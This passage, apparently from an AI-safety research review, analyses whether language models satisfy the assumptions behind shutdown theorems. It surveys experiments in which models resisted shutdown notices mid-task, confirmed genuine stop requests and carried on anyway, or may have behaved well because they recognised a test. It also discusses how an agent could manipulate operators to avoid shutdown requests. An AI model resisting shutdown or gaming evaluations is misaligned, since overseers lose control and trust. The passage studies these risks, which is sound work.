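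Models seem inclined to fill in gaps when they reason about preferences. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models preferences that left two bundles of goods incomparable, so the correct answer was "can't decide". The two models in one of its checks almost never gave that answer, though they correctly answered every matching question that had a definite answer. They tended to apply a lexical rule that they hadn't been given. The models were reasoning about preferences they were given, not their own, but a POST-agent that reasoned about its preferences in words might make the same mistake and complete them.

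*Mind the Gap* (2026) lets models answer moral dilemmas with "equal" or "depends", which roughly separates indifference from an inability to decide. Researchers could combine this format with the ladders. If a model still answered "depends" after one option had improved, that would be much better evidence of a gap than an even split.

### Several rankings in one model

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) challenges the idea that one noisy ranking explains a model's choices. Suppose a model ranks options on a single scale with independent noise. If it chooses A over B and B over C 90 percent of the time each, it must choose A over C at least 90 percent of the time. A rate of 60 percent would break this rule without creating a cycle, so the rule is stricter than the one Mazeika and colleagues tested.

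Seven open-weight models broke the rule more often than noise could explain in nearly every test. The models compared jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and people whom a runaway car might kill. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. The violations remained when the researchers held the prompt and the order of the options fixed.

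Chawla and colleagues suggest that such a model has several internally consistent rankings and follows one of them each time it chooses. Assuming several rankings often predicted held-back choices better than assuming one. The estimated number of rankings varied widely. Gemma 4 31B had one for the car dilemmas and about three for jokes, while DeepSeek-R1 14B had nearly five for the dilemmas. But each ranking need not be a system of values, since OLMo 3 7B also had nearly five for city populations, where the differences are more likely to be mistakes.

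A model that switches between rankings could appear to satisfy POST without being safe. Suppose a model picks one of two rankings at random at the start of each run and follows it throughout. One ranks lives only by their total number of facts. The other puts every short life above every long one, and counts facts only between lives of the same length. The model then splits its choices evenly between a short life with 50 facts and a long one with 150, even if the long life's total rises to a million. Between lives of equal length, it always picks the one with more facts. But in the fact-finding case, it chooses Prevent half the time and Cause the other half, and never chooses Leave.

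Tests that offer lives whose length is certain can't distinguish this model from a neutral agent. A test in which the model has to give something up to influence its shutdown can distinguish the two, which is a good reason to give that part of the DReST experiments more weight.

### Lotteries, menus and behavior

Mazeika and colleagues also tested how models handle risk by comparing a model's score for a lottery with the probability-weighted average score of the lottery's possible outcomes. The two were closer in more capable models, even when the model had to work out the probabilities itself. This is evidence for Better Chances, since a model that values lotteries this way will prefer a higher chance of the outcome it likes more. It is also indirect evidence for Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries.

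To test whether models value things as means, the researchers wrote 20 scenarios in which a starting situation leads to a good or bad result with different probabilities. The more capable a model was, the more it tended to score starting situations by their likely results. The effect disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic. This kind of one-step-ahead thinking is most of what Backward Induction requires.

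The evidence on patience is more mixed. Mazeika and colleagues offered models $1,000 now or a different sum after one to 60 months. Larger models' choices fitted a hyperbolic curve more closely. Such a curve falls steeply at first and then levels off, so distant rewards keep considerable weight. But the main analysis left out models whose answers followed no consistent curve, which may partly explain why *Sparks of Rationality* found much less order in similar choices.

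Surveys of pairs can't test Option Set Independence, because every choice has exactly two options. A closely related condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, says that adding a third option shouldn't change the relative odds of choosing the first two. Models satisfied this condition least well of those tested in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026). The paper also counts a model's preferences as complete if it chooses only from the options offered, a test that an agent with many preferential gaps would pass.

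Models may not always act on their rankings. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option they scored highest a little over 60 percent of the time. In the remaining cases, either the ranking changed when the model had no list of options, which violates Option Set Independence, or the model chose something it ranked lower, which violates the unlisted assumption. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* also reports a gap between models' fitted utilities and their behavior.

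Mazeika and colleagues asked models to rate futures in which their own preferences had been reversed, and larger models rated more severe reversals lower. The researchers note that this doesn't show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) found more inconsistency when models had to give numbers. The models estimated how much a person would pay for various items. The difference between two prices should equal the payment that would make the person willing to swap one item for the other, but no single utility function could reproduce the answers. The models were judging somebody else's preferences, so the result is more relevant to agents' estimates of what their users want than to the agents' own preferences.

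### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Thorstad describes an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of math problems. Partway through, the model saw a notice that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. Three models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs when not told to allow shutdown.

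An instruction to allow shutdown cut resistance to 2 percent in o3 and to zero in GPT-5, but only to 72 percent in Grok 4. Adding that the model should allow shutdown even if doing so interfered with the task left Grok 4 at 67 percent. Giving the shutdown instruction priority over all others lowered Grok 4's rate to 2 percent.

In 2025, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda examined a similar setting in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* They used a stricter measure, on which any response other than immediate compliance was a failure. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 1,000 runs in each condition:

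| Condition | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Instructions don't mention shutdown | 7% |
| Instructions say to comply with a shutdown notice | 84% |
| Instructions also say that this takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and the model learns that a newer one will replace it | 100% |
| Notice arrives only after the model has finished the task | 100% |

The o3 and o4-mini models also complied every time in the last three conditions. Thorstad cites the follow-up as evidence that resistance disappears when models know the reason for a request. The experiment does show that stating the priority clearly helps, but it can't show that reasons help, because the researchers added the reason only to instructions that already stated the priority and already produced full compliance. The new wording also told models exactly how to comply, since some had stopped work without taking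 the step that would shut them down. That added instruction may account for part of the improvement.

Perfect compliance in 1,000 runs is still consistent with a true failure rate of about 0.3 percent. Google DeepMind doesn't claim that its wording would work elsewhere, and Schlatter and colleagues' clarified prompts were less effective even in Google DeepMind's version of the test.

### Preference, misunderstanding or habit

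The same resistance could have several causes, and they would respond differently to these changes:

| Cause | Shutdown gets clear priority | Task is already finished | Assumption that the cause bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model wants to keep running for its own sake | Resistance may continue | Resistance continues | The preference in the First Theorem |
| The model wants to finish the task | Resistance stops if obedience matters more to it | Resistance stops | The preference in the First Theorem |
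| The model misunderstands what its users want | Resistance stops | Resistance stops | Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation |
| The model has a habit of finishing tasks | Resistance stops if the instruction triggers another habit | Resistance stops | The unlisted assumption |

A model that resists shutdown only because it misunderstands its instructions presumably cares whether it defies its users, so it violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation. A model acting from habit isn't comparing outcomes, and may violate the assumption that an agent never chooses one option when it prefers another.

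The results count against a strong wish to survive but don't distinguish between the other three causes. When Gemini failed to comply, its written reasoning mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress, which is consistent with all three. The reasoning also included speculation about whether the notice was part of the challenge in a third of the failures without a warning, and in 89 percent of the smaller number that occurred after a warning.

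One reader of the Google DeepMind post objected that a model that avoids shutdown to finish its task is already reasoning in the way people worry about. One author replied that the behavior could depend on facts about this one task and not on a general tendency toward self-preservation. Under the First Theorem, the objection is right. The fact-finder has no wish to survive and prevents the button press only because it would find more facts by staying on. A model can therefore lack a survival drive and still fall under the theorem. An instruction can still stop a model from interfering if it puts obeying ahead of finishing its work, but a test with ten math problems at stake can't show whether it would still obey with ten thousand.

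### Newer models at work

Biyani and colleagues tested newer models on more realistic tasks by inserting shutdown requests into recordings of agents at work. They used 50 tasks from each of two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and 50 recorded sessions with software developers. They tested seven models, using six wordings of the request and ten positions in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests.

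In the main tests, models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their operator. The overall failure rates of 0.8 to 3.6 percent come from these tests. The researchers also ran a smaller set on the two benchmarks in which the request was plain text that nobody could verify:

| Model | SWE-bench, with check | SWE-bench, without | Terminal-Bench, with check | Terminal-Bench, without |
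|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 8.7% | 11.7% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 16.0% | 8.5% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 11.0% | 3.9% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 6.7% | 1.1% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 3.7% |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 23.0% |

Doubt about who is asking seems to explain much of the difference. Fable 5 failed to comply with 23 percent of unverified requests on Terminal-Bench, but it also ignored 31 of 32 fake requests that the researchers planted in its data. GPT-5.6-Sol complied with genuine requests much more often, but stopped for 12 of the 32 fakes. Part of the difference may come from the instructions that introduced the signature check, because they also listed stopping as an action the model could take.

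Some models confirmed that a request was genuine and carried on anyway. These cases made up 61 percent of the failures in the developer sessions, 25 percent on SWE-bench and 11 percent on Terminal-Bench, but less than 1 percent of all tests in each setting. They can't be due to doubts about authority, so they are the best evidence here that some models tend to finish the task, whether by preference or habit. Even so, in 18.5 percent of the failures in the developer sessions, the model agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone, which looks more like confusion than resistance.

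The stated reasons for failures differed between settings. The most common on Terminal-Bench was that the request looked suspicious (39 percent of failures), and the most common in the developer sessions was that the task came first (26 percent). On SWE-bench, more than half of the failures had no stated reason. Biyani and colleagues warn that a stated reason doesn't establish a motive. The wording of the request also had unexpected effects. In the tests without a signature check, a notice that the model had used 95 percent of its token budget and must stop caused the most failures, 21 percent on SWE-bench and 31 percent on Terminal-Bench. In the main tests, Kimi responded to such a notice with a plan to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out.

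A model might behave well only because it recognizes that it is being tested. Biyani and colleagues had two other models estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. The estimates averaged 0.95 and 0.98 for the benchmark transcripts, so good behavior in them is weaker evidence of how a model behaves outside tests. The estimates for the developer sessions averaged 0.79, about the same as the 0.81 for transcripts of real use.

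The largest limitation is that every test examines only what a model does after a shutdown request has arrived. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never making a request would get a perfect score. The tests therefore measure the first requirement, shutting down when told to, and give little evidence about the second. They also give models goals only through the task, so they can't show how a model would behave when pursuing a goal it acquired in training.

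### Goals that fit the same training

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) gives a theoretical reason to expect such goals to favor avoiding shutdown. Its argument starts from the fact that training does not fully determine an agent's goal. In CoinRun, a platform game, developers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level, so wanting the coin and wanting to reach the end both fit the training perfectly. When the developers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Krakovna and Kramar define the training-compatible goal set as all the goals for which the agent's behavior in training is optimal.

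They then imagine an agent in a new situation, from which it can't get back to any state it saw in training. One action shuts it down. Others lead to states it can visit repeatedly. Rewards are never negative, and the agent collects the reward for shutting down only once.

Suppose the agent has a discount factor of 0.8 and a goal that gives a total reward of 10 for being off and a reward of 1 for each step in a certain room. Staying in the room forever is worth 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …, or 5, so the agent shuts down. If we swap the two rewards, being off is worth 1 and staying in the room is worth 50, so the agent stays on. Both goals fit the training equally well because the agent never saw either state in training.

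Swapping the rewards doesn't always turn a goal that favors staying on into one that favors shutdown. With rewards of 3 for being off and 2 for the room, the agent stays on both before and after the swap. If there are *n* suitable rooms, every goal that favors shutdown has *n* different counterparts that favor staying on, so at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals favor staying on. With nine rooms, that is at least nine in ten.

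The result depends on how patient the agent is. If the room takes three extra steps to reach, staying there is worth more than a single immediate reward of the same size only if the discount factor is above about 0.68. Below that, the swap may fail. The result also depends on rewards never being negative. With −10 for being off and −1 for the room, the agent stays on, and after a swap it shuts down. When every reward is negative, the losses add up for as long as the agent stays on, so the count favors shutdown.

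Krakovna and Kramar turn this count into a prediction by assuming that the agent is equally likely to learn any goal in the set. Thorstad rejects this assumption because real models apply general lessons to new cases. If the assumption were true, a model that had learned not to steal garden snakes would have at most a 50% chance of leaving an unattended albino snake alone, and each additional option, such as using the snake to scare children, would lower that chance.

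Thorstad is right about the assumption, which Krakovna and Kramar themselves list among their simplifications. Their CoinRun example also supports him. An agent with a randomly chosen goal would probably have wandered around the new levels, but the CoinRun agent ran competently to the end.

But CoinRun also illustrates that a model can generalize in an orderly way and still learn the wrong lesson. Thorstad expects a model to infer from experience that it should honor shutdown requests. It could also infer from the same experience that it should finish what it has started, and some of the models in the shutdown tests behaved as though they had learned this. The theorem therefore gives no usable probability that a real model will avoid shutdown, and Thorstad's objection doesn't show that the probability is low. Developers would have to find out which features of training a model carries over.

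### How well the assumptions hold for current models

| Assumption | Main evidence | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | One scale predicts about 94% of stated choices, but few tests could detect a gap | Fairly strong for stated choices |
| Transitivity | Few cycles among varied outcomes, more disorder among similar ones | Fairly strong in large models |
| Option Set Independence | Most surveys offer only two options, and results with more are poor | Weak |
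| Better Chances | Models value lotteries roughly by their average outcome | Moderate |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | The same results, with no direct test | Indirect |
| Backward Induction | Models value situations by where they lead | Strong for one step ahead |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | A clear instruction often stops resistance | Doubtful after a request, unknown before one |
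| A utility for each timestep, with Pareto Indifference | None | Unknown |
| Patience | Models complete long tasks, but their stated choices over time are inconsistent | Moderate within a task, unknown beyond it |
| The agent never chooses an action it disprefers | The largest models named their top-scored option a little over 60% of the time | Weak, but growing with scale |

Trained models are more likely to meet the conditions of the Second Theorem than the assumptions that link preference to action. A typical large model probably prefers one of two futures in most cases, including many where the futures differ in whether it keeps running. Today it doesn't reliably interfere with shutdown, apparently because it follows instructions and doesn't consistently pursue what it ranks highest. Neither protection is stable. Mazeika and colleagues found that models act on their rankings more often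 as they become more capable, and the tests of instruction-following cover only small stakes and requests that people have already made.
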